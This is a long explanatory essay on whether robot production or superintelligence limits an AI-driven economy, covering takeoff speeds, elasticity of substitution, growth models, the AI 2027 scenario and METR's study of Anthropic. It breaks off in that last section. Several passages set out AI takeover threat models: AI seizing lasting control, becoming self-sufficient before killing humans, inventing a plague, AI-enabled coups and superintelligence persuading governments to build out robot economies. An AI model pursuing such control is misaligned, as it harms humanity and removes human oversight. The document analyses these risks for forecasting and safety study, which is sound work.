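# Robots or superintelligence: what limits an AI-driven economy and an AI takeover

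## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Much of the argument over how AI will change the economy starts from the difference between copying software and building robots. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a company that owns one can run millions of copies at once if it has enough chips and electricity. A robot needs motors, gears, sensors and a factory to assemble them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because few of the robots could do useful work.

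Suppose AI outperforms people at every job they do on a computer. People or robots would still have to pour concrete for foundations and repair the chip plants that supply the AI. Some forecasters expect this physical work to hold the economy back for decades. Others expect very capable AI to remove this limit within a few years, perhaps much sooner, by designing better robots and planning the factories.

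The answer matters for safety as well as growth. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of research on AI risk, points out that AI today can mostly cause physical harm only through people, and that the most dangerous actions require several people to cooperate. Dexterous robots that could maintain themselves would remove that check and give the states that had them a new source of industrial and military strength.

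### The main terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human experts to transforming the world. People also use the word for the speed of this change. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff more narrowly, as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive work. A superintelligence doesn't need a body under this definition, so one could exist in a data center while ports and power stations remained unchanged.

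Much of the dispute concerns two feedback loops. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the improved software does the next round of research faster, so progress accelerates even with a roughly fixed stock of chips. In what Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so physical output keeps growing without human labor. According to Coefficient Giving's summary, they argue that the need for human workers has been the main constraint on rapid industrial growth in the past.

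People who expect the software loop to run first describe a superintelligence-first route, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence before anyone automates the physical economy. On the economy-first route, AI spreads through many industries first, and the resulting growth supplies the chips, energy and data for further AI progress. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend this route in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They call it a "general automation explosion" and predict several disruptive waves of job automation before AI has any explosive effect on growth or technology.

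A takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It could happen without anyone dying. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. But if they killed every human without self-sufficient AI, they would destroy themselves too. Self-sufficient AI means AI together with the machines, mines, chip plants and power stations that let it survive and multiply with no humans alive. Coefficient Giving, by contrast with Cotra, treats self-sufficiency as a precondition for any durable takeover.

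### Cotra's yardstick

People can mean very different things by terms like "human-level" AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Cotra described a panel in New York in 2024. The moderator asked whether AI able to do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030, and seven or eight of about ten panelists raised their hands. A couple of questions later, eight of them said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they gave a much milder account of what they had agreed to.

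Cotra's remedy is to measure takeoff by its effects on the physical world, a method she sets out in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, another essay in Planned Obsolescence. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over the last 20 years or so. She then supposes that at some point in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields will make in each calendar year.

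On the "fast takeoff" view, technological progress becomes enormously faster after a short delay. Once AI fully automates AI research, software improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then develops molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), computer emulations of whole human brains and spacecraft that approach the speed of light, all within months, weeks or even days. People working at their usual pace would have needed centuries. For example, two centuries of progress in two months is a rate of 1,200 years of progress per year.

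A "slow takeoff" is slow only by comparison, because within years it produces a world that nobody today would recognize. AI still improves AI in an accelerating loop, but the loop gets going only when machines have also taken over the physical work in AI's whole supply chain. The acceleration is therefore more gradual, and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all the thinking in science.

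Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger of AI hold another view, that there will be no takeoff at all. They expect AI to speed research up modestly, or merely to keep progress going when it would otherwise have stalled, so the speedup factor stays close to one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take a position between these answers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect something like a century of progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. They expect this even if AI never accelerates its own software development and companies soon stop adding compute (the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas).

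The yardstick counts discoveries and gains in efficiency, but not machines. A design for a better robot arm raises the number at once, but building a million of those arms adds nothing more. Even a very high number would therefore leave open how soon robots could do most of the world's physical work. The number itself also depends on physical work. Improving a battery, for example, requires mixing chemicals and running tests, so an AI that does only the intellectual work must find people or machines to do the rest. Much of the gap between the fast and slow answers comes from disagreement over how much of this physical work better thinking could save.

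### Why so much hangs on one number

Cotra argues that this number underlies many disagreements that seem to be about other things. One is whether the first country to develop human-level AI would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A six-month lead in AI would mean a lead of about six months in weapons if physical technology advances one year per year, but six centuries if it advances 1,200 years per year. The number also affects the chance of human extinction, which depends on whether AI systems could easily invent both a plague that kills everyone and the self-replicating hardware they would need afterwards. It affects the case for slowing down too, since a pause of a year or two would achieve little if little is about to happen, but a great deal if the technology of 2100 is about to arrive and that of 2200 will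 soon follow.

In Cotra's experience, people's views on AI policy closely track how fast they expect AI to change the world. People who want to accelerate AI tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread by default, and they would like to cut that to 35. People who fear catastrophe expect an upheaval lasting perhaps a week, a year or five years, and they would like to stretch it to ten years. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, remarked that the two camps might want a similar pace, even though one is trying to speed AI up and the other to slow it down.

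Opinions differ just as widely when takeoff is measured by economic output. Wiblin put the low end at an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year and the high end at peak growth of 1,000% a year or more. Cotra traces the gap to two readings of history. Skeptics look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2% a year and the arrival of electricity, radio, television, computers and the internet caused no visible jump in the growth rate. Their opponents look at the last 10,000 years. Growth may have been around 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and they argue that it sped up because more people produced more ideas, which raised food production, which supported more people. AI and robots that make more AI and robots could restart that loop.

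Estimates of ancient economic output are rough, so skeptics have reason to distrust conclusions based on them. But the 2% record comes from a period when every new technology still needed human workers to build and run it, so it is a poor test of what happens when machines do that work too. Cotra, who says she is partial to the faster side, adds that each camp can explain the other's mistake. Skeptics say people have always expected the latest invention to change everything. Their opponents reply that the specific obstacles skeptics name might keep growth below 1,000%, but that none of them explains why it should stop at 2% or even 10%.

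### Two kinds of bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits total output, no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. Scott Alexander worked on AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck. Bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of compute, slow the arrival of superintelligence, while bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, slow AI's effect on the economy.

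If both kinds of bottleneck are serious, the result is an economy-first route that lasts decades. AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to get a little smarter again. Without the bottlenecks to AI progress, the result is the superintelligence-first route. AI reaches superintelligence before factory build times can slow it down, which leaves, in Alexander's words, "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged." A forecaster then has to estimate what full superintelligences could do with the factories, laws and workers of an ordinary human economy, rather than how fast slightly better AI can automate a world that slightly weaker AI has already reorganized.

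Two combinations remain. If AI progress depends on ever more chips, but factories can be built quickly and regulators don't intervene, the AI-driven economy still arrives before superintelligence, but within years instead of decades. This is close to Cotra's slow takeoff. If neither kind of bottleneck is serious, superintelligence probably still comes first, because copying better software takes less time than building anything physical, and robots follow soon after.

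So bottlenecks to AI progress mostly determine the order of events, and bottlenecks to automation mostly determine how long the physical world takes to catch up. Evidence about which route is more likely has to come from AI research, especially from how much it depends on more compute. Even good data on robot factories cannot show this. The two kinds of bottleneck are also more tightly linked on the economy-first route, where AI progress is limited by the supply of chips, which is limited by the number of factories.

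### Where AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long chains of work on their own, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR (2026) had expanded its set of test tasks in January, raising the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gave it firmer estimates for the more recent models. AI also wrote most of the code at leading companies. Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's production code by June, according to Stan's *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

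Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to a company figure reported in September (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The gap between 80% for code and 26% for research matters for the superintelligence-first route, because a software-only intelligence explosion needs AI that can run the research, and writing code is only part of that.

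Robotics had produced no comparable results. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, neither Cotra nor Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks that the humanoid robots now on sale can do much, but they disagree by decades about what comes next. Lee thinks that things in the physical world always take longer than people expect. Someone who expects superintelligence first would predict this gap between software and robotics, while someone who expects the economy to come first can answer that software is one industry among many and happened to be an easy one.

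### When, how fast and under whose control

Debates about AI and robots often merge the questions of when the transformation starts, how fast it then goes, and who or what ends up in control. Focusing on timing can obscure the question of speed. The New York panelists, for example, gave an early date for human-level AI but expected an ordinary decade to follow. Cotra notes that people who forecast human-level AI within a year or two tend to mean a mild version of it, which makes the stretch from there to superintelligence look longer than it would under a strict definition.

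Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Impact takeoff depends much more on bottlenecks and on people's decisions about where to use AI. A shortage of robots would delay impact on either route, and it would also delay capabilities if AI progress had to wait for machines to build more chip plants.

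Control is a separate matter from the speed of a takeoff. Whether the takeoff is fast or slow, people could stay in charge if the AI systems did what their owners wanted, and could lose control if the systems did not. Even if humans kept control, only a few of them might hold it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is summarized in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or one person, could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. One reason they give is that military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems. A leader who depends on soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to obey. Software alone might replace the staff who do office work, but replacing soldiers would take physical machines.

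## What it takes for one input to be a bottleneck

People who call robots the bottleneck in an AI-run economy can mean that growth would start late, be slow, or stop at some level.

A delay makes growth start later but doesn't make it any slower once it starts. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Robots would cause a delay if companies needed several years to build the first large robot factories and output then grew as fast as it would have without the wait.

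A scarce input can also limit the rate of growth for decades. Suppose a region's factories could otherwise double their output every year, but each product takes a fixed amount of electricity and the power company can add only 10% to its supply each year. Factory output then grows by 10% a year. After 25 years, it is more than ten times as high but still growing by only 10% a year.

Inference Magazine illustrates a ceiling with a business that automates its cotton weaving when its packaging machine is already at capacity. The business saves money on weaving but can't produce more goods.

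A five-year delay would change the date of an industrial explosion and little else. A ceiling at twice today's output would rule one out.

### How easily one input replaces another

Whether a scarce input imposes a ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, and companies respond by using 0.7% more of it per unit of physical work, the elasticity is 0.7.

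Economists often assume that the elasticity stays constant however much the inputs change. Output is then

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Y is output, s is the elasticity, and a is the weight on the input K, between 0 and 1. K and L usually stand for capital and labor, but the argument about robots is clearer if K is physical capacity (machines, buildings and human hands) and L is cognitive work, whether people or AI do it. In *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy in roughly this way. They conclude that if the two parts complement each other, extra intelligence adds less and less to output, however fast AI grows. Kording's example, in an interview with Penn Today, is a person restacking books on a table. A cleverer person might find a quicker method, but moving the books by hand would still take some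 minimum amount of time.

If s is 0.7 and a is 0.5, one unit of each input gives an output of 1. Suppose K stays at 1 while AI raises L, the supply of cognitive work, without limit. Because r is about −0.43, the term L^r shrinks toward zero, and output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/r), or about five times its starting level.

Other elasticities give very different results. The table shows output, starting from 1, when cognitive work increases and physical capacity doesn't.

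| Elasticity | 10 times the cognitive work | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a). With these numbers, output rises with the square root of cognitive work and never levels off. Above 1, the economy could produce output with no physical capacity, which is hard to believe for goods like food or steel. At 0.9, output has a ceiling, but it hardly matters because output stays far below it even with a thousand times the cognitive work.

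All these figures hold physical capacity fixed. Doubling that capacity doubles the ceiling, so an economy at its ceiling grows at the same rate as its supply of machines and manual labor. Its growth would then depend largely on how fast it produces robots.

Nobody knows the true elasticity of substitution between office work and physical work, since no economy has ever had a thousand times as much of one while the other stayed the same. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett tried to estimate it using evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of the US workforce switched to working online. Automating remote work doubles the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario and makes it more than ten times as large in the one Barnett thinks more likely.

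*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on a discussion forum, objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so they are weak evidence about the rest. It also describes a toy economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs remote and hands-on work in nearly fixed proportions. The economy's elasticity starts above 10 because customers can easily switch between the two firms' products, but once they have switched, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. Other parameter settings with equally rigid firms allow a 50-fold increase. The model therefore shows that a high elasticity measured over small changes is poor evidence about very large ones, though it doesn't establish that the real ceiling is low.

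### Cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol described how, when productivity rises in some industries but not others, more and more spending goes to the work that hasn't improved. Economists call this cost disease. As factories make goods more cheaply, wages rise. A haircut takes as long as before, but the hairdresser could now earn more elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive. According to Inference Magazine, agriculture fell from 90% of GDP to 0.8% after machines took over much of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI, suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

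Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of those three, now calls such tasks "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may achieve little. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, however good its other parts were. Jones's main economic example is computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed at its usual 2% a year. Jones also argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one link to do great damage.

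### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the whole economy on this idea. Production consists of a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. A machine or a person can do each task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so companies automate a task once a machine costs no more than a person. The switch itself saves almost nothing, but the task gets cheaper from then on as machines improve.

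They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Published estimates for capital and labor mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks must be lower because companies can also change which tasks they give to machines. Computers' share of business income also suggests a low elasticity. It rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3%, although computers are now used almost everywhere. If computing power easily replaced other inputs, the share should have grown.

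At this elasticity, even infinite productivity in some tasks adds little to GDP. Infinitely good software would raise it by less than 2%. If AI did all cognitive work infinitely well, and that work accounts for a third of GDP, the gain would be 18%. (Conversable Economist quotes 19% from Jones's later journal article.) But this calculation assumes that office workers who lose their jobs don't take up physical work.

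For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far companies had automated each one over the years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The forecast then runs in two versions:

- If automation continues as in private business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate.
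- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, which is the model's way of showing that growth accelerates without limit.

The second version begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the real rate. In both versions, long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they do, weak links only delay explosive growth. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slower version, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from decades of ordinary growth figures which case we were in.

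The exact numbers deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19% in January and 13% in March. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast version reaches 13% in 2040, up from just under 10%. The results also depend heavily on the ChatGPT estimates of the pace of past automation. If the true pace was half the estimate, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

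Critics have mostly objected to what the model leaves out. Responding to the January draft, Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in the model improve all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate supply of digital workers that could grow much faster than the human workforce, and no way for AI to improve itself faster than other technology. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

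Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes nearly all the disagreement to robots. The blogger expects robots that do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Once people are no longer the weak link, the elasticity that slows Jones's forecast stops mattering. The blogger accepts the model's logic but disputes when robots will be able to do the remaining work, which can't be determined from the last 70 years of growth data.

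### The Clancy and Besiroglu debate

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu discuss how likely explosive growth is once AI can do most or all human tasks. Explosive growth here means growth about ten times as fast as in the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy imagines that inventing new technology requires many tasks and that machines take over half of them. If the displaced workers do nothing, progress is no faster, because the other half of the tasks still take as long as before. If they retrain and help with the remaining tasks, each one gets twice as many workers and invention takes half the time. Now suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while invention gets 1% harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays steady, much as it did in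 the 20th century. For growth to accelerate, automation has to speed up greatly or reach every task.

Besiroglu replies that AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if people always had to do a quarter of all tasks. Whether that is right depends on the elasticity. Suppose people do every task at the start, and the workers AI replaces then spread out over the remaining quarter. In a model like Jones and Tonetti's, a tenfold gain then requires an elasticity of about 0.4, and a hundredfold gain about 0.7. At their figure of 0.3, output rises about sevenfold at most.

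Besiroglu also argues that a low elasticity would delay explosive growth rather than prevent it. The harder it is to do without the tasks not yet automated, the more output jumps when machines take them over. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make the same point about slow automation, since the last tasks automated are worth much more than the first. With an elasticity of 0.3 and workers who move freely between tasks, automating the first half of all tasks raises output about 2.7-fold, and going from 95% to 97.5% raises it about 2.7-fold again.

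Clancy doubts that machines will get through the last tasks quickly. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of them decisive alone. Robots may not work well, and an AI may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice because the work produces data only that fast. Crops take time to grow, drugs need clinical trials, and audiences may insist on human performers. Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once or replace some with simulations, and that the potential profits would create pressure to change any rule that stood in the way.

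Clancy's strongest evidence is the record of steady 2% growth that skeptics cite. Besiroglu responds that past machines each took over a narrow piece of work and required expensive changes around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Both agree that explosive growth most likely requires faster or complete automation, so the historical record is evidence against explosive growth only if AI spreads from task to task as slowly as earlier machines did. Besiroglu ends by calling anything from 25% to 75% a reasonable estimate of the probability of explosive growth.

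### If people must still do one task in 20

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) answers the weak-links argument more directly. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, supposes that machines can do everything except one task in 20. The people they replace can all move to that task, so output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated that task too by then.

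The arithmetic holds even under the harshest assumption about substitution, an elasticity of zero, where every product needs every task in fixed proportions. Twenty times the workers on the missing task then allow 20 times the output. Any higher elasticity allows more. Jones and Tonetti's 18% figure for cognitive work is much smaller partly because they assume workers don't move between tasks.

How much output can grow therefore depends on whether the freed workers can do the missing task. Most could start cleaning or carrying within days, but repairing the machines in a chip plant would take long training, and many would never manage it. If only one in four could do the missing task, output could grow a little less than sixfold. Extra workers also help only where a shortage of workers is the problem. They wouldn't make concrete set faster or persuade a planning authority to issue permits.

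Binder's 20-fold figure also depends on which tasks are counted. It holds if the one missing task in 20 takes up 5% of the work that people do now. Jones and Tonetti include tasks that machines took over long ago, and they estimate that people already do only 19% of the total. If that share shrank to 5%, each remaining task would have about four times as many workers.

Binder deals with cost disease by measuring physical output instead of GDP, because military power and material abundance depend on physical output. Babysitting and singing may well become expensive compared with manufactured goods, and GDP may grow more slowly as a result, but that doesn't stop factories from making more steel, robots or weapons. Many of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia or teaching kindergarten, would do little to limit the number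 of robots. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to the work that an industrial explosion needs.

Most importantly, Binder assumes that robots already do the other 19 tasks. The argument is about an economy where only a few tasks remain hard to automate, and it applies much less if AI can think but capable robots are scarce. In Barnett's classification, about 34% of tasks can be done remotely. If those tasks take up a third of working time and AI takes over all of them, moving all the displaced workers into physical jobs would increase the physical workforce by only about half.

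## The superintelligence-first route

People who expect superintelligence first agree that AI will do much of the world's thinking while capable robots are still scarce. They expect the shortage to end quickly, because the engineers working on it will by then be AI systems far better than any human. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI companies automate AI research before most other work, because it happens on computers and many of its results are easy to measure.
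2. Better software gives a company more and better AI researchers on the same chips, so each round of research goes faster than the last.
3. This loop reaches superintelligence in about a year or less.
4. Superintelligence then automates the physical economy within a few years.

People who accept only part of this may expect a very different future. For example, someone who thinks AI will automate research but doubts that research will then speed up should expect steady progress with fewer human researchers.

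### The software phase of AI 2027

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander rewrote much of the text to make it livelier. The team published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

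The story uses a multiplier to track how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more compute accounts for the rest.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a useful but scatterbrained coder | 1.5 |
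| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, now doing most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

In the forecast, full superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. To get these dates, the forecasters estimated how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortened those estimates according to how much AI would help. They thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

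A shortage of compute already slows the research in this story. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. They make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding is only part of research. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but algorithmic progress is only 50 times faster because the company lacks the chips to run enough experiments. Its total compute keeps growing at the usual rate, so overall AI progress speeds up by much less than algorithmic progress. In June, for example, algorithmic progress is 10 times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster.

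### From the data center to the factory

By mid-2028 OpenBrain's AI is far beyond the best humans in every field, and it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons. China's AI tells the Chinese government the same about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive most regulations for new factories and laboratories. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. The AI gives these workers detailed instructions for building each factory through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

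Car plants and other existing factories switch to making robots. Those robots help build better factories, which make better robots. Most of the new capacity goes into further expansion, and by the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, or about 750 times the world's output of humanoid robots in 2025, though the story's figure includes other kinds of robots. On its own, the robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. By 2030 it is big enough for the AI to do without people.

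The precedent is the Second World War, when the United States converted much of its civilian industry to weapons production within a few years. Alexander's main example on Astral Codex Ten is Willow Run, a bomber plant that the government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, the plant was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and an existing company that knew how to build and staff factories.

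Alexander expects superintelligence to have the same advantages. Investors would want a share in it, and a government that held back could see a rival's economy grow by 50% a year while its own grew by 25%. To get factories, OpenAI could have bought Ford in 2025, when it was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined. The special economic zones would come a little later, since human workers at existing car plants in ordinary cities would probably have to build the first robots.

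The scenario then assumes that superintelligence could do in one year what took three in the 1940s. Alexander is skeptical, but can offer only "vague heuristics" as objections, and the other forecasters have studied the question more closely. A more specific reason for doubt is that Willow Run made a bomber that another company had already designed and flown, whereas the converted car plants would have to make robots that nobody had ever built in large numbers. A superintelligence might make far fewer mistakes than Ford's managers did, but it would still need to make and test the first parts to find the faults its simulations had missed.

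If the conversion took three years instead of one, production would reach a million robots a month around 2030. That would give people more time to react, but superintelligence would still come first.

### How the dates have changed

When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that can do everything, but most of them thought it would probably take longer. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* saying that changes to their model had made the median a year and a half later, though 2027 was still a serious possibility. In November they added a reminder that they didn't know when such AI would arrive, and in December they corrected a graph they had drawn with the wrong curve.

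These revisions concern when AI becomes good enough to start the loop, and give little information about how fast the loop would then run. Someone could push every date in the story back by five years and still expect superintelligence within a year of the superhuman coder.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Suppose that each time software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, twice as many researchers would finish it in three quarters of the time. If the first doubling took four months, the second would take three and the third a little over two. At that rate, even an endless series of doublings would be over in 16 months. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as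 the last, it would take 1.5 times as long, and progress would slow down.

No real series is endless, because software can get only so efficient. In the scenario's example, an AI workforce makes research 100 times faster. If human researchers would have run out of improvements in five to ten years, the AI systems would run out in 18 to 37 days. A loop can therefore be very fast and still stop short of superintelligence. Whether it gets there depends on how much room for improvement is left when it starts.

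The arithmetic above also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in their Epoch AI essay on broad automation. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes compute, and a company that gains a million AI researchers but no extra chips can't run many more tests. If labor and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41% more research. Each doubling in the first example then takes 6% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding.

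Erdil and Barnett think the true elasticity may be even lower. They borrow a figure of 0.7 from research on how easily manufacturers replace workers with machines. If labor and compute have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.7 means that unlimited AI labor could make software research only about five times faster on a fixed stock of chips. A tenfold speedup would require an elasticity above about 0.77, and the fiftyfold speedup in AI 2027 would require one above about 0.85. Erdil puts the chance of a tenfold acceleration in software progress at about 10%.

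### The replies to the compute objection

The 0.7 figure is a weak point because it describes factories making ordinary adjustments in response to the prices of labor and equipment, and AI research may work very differently. An extra worker on an assembly line can't do much without a machine, but a better researcher can choose a more informative experiment, run it on a smaller model or notice early that it is failing. The elasticity could therefore be higher than 0.7. It could also be lower, since some discoveries may show up only in very large training runs.

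Alexander accepts that the objection points in the right direction, but replies on Astral Codex Ten that many small gains remain possible even with fixed compute, and that these gains compound. For example, researchers who think faster can start the next experiment sooner. The forecasters also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but the same compute, and most answered "somewhat faster." Their answers are evidence against a complete standstill, but fall far short of 50 times faster.

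Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a stronger reply. As the loop proceeds, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so the same chips can run more experiments with models of that ability. Researchers can also learn a lot from small models. Davidson therefore expects a shortage of compute to slow the loop mainly in its later stages. This argument holds only if results from small models carry over to large ones. If researchers must keep testing their ideas at the largest scale their chips allow, better algorithms improve the models in those tests but don't increase the number of tests.

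Davidson and a colleague, Tom Houlden, also modeled how far the loop would go once AI had fully automated AI research. The result depends mainly on how much faster research becomes at the start, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how far software is from its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

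Those estimates are lower than the pace in the AI 2027 story, which, judging by its multipliers, fits roughly ten years of ordinary AI progress into the last nine months of 2027. Davidson and Houlden's model gives progress that fast about a one-in-five chance. Their ranges for the three inputs are largely educated guesses, so the percentages mostly reflect their uncertainty. Still, three years of progress in one would be a dramatic acceleration, and might be enough to reach superintelligence if AI had already automated all of AI research.

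### METR's study of Anthropic

In late 2026 outsiders got their first good look at how much AI was speeding up research at a leading company. Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data and employees from August 12 to October 29, and METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

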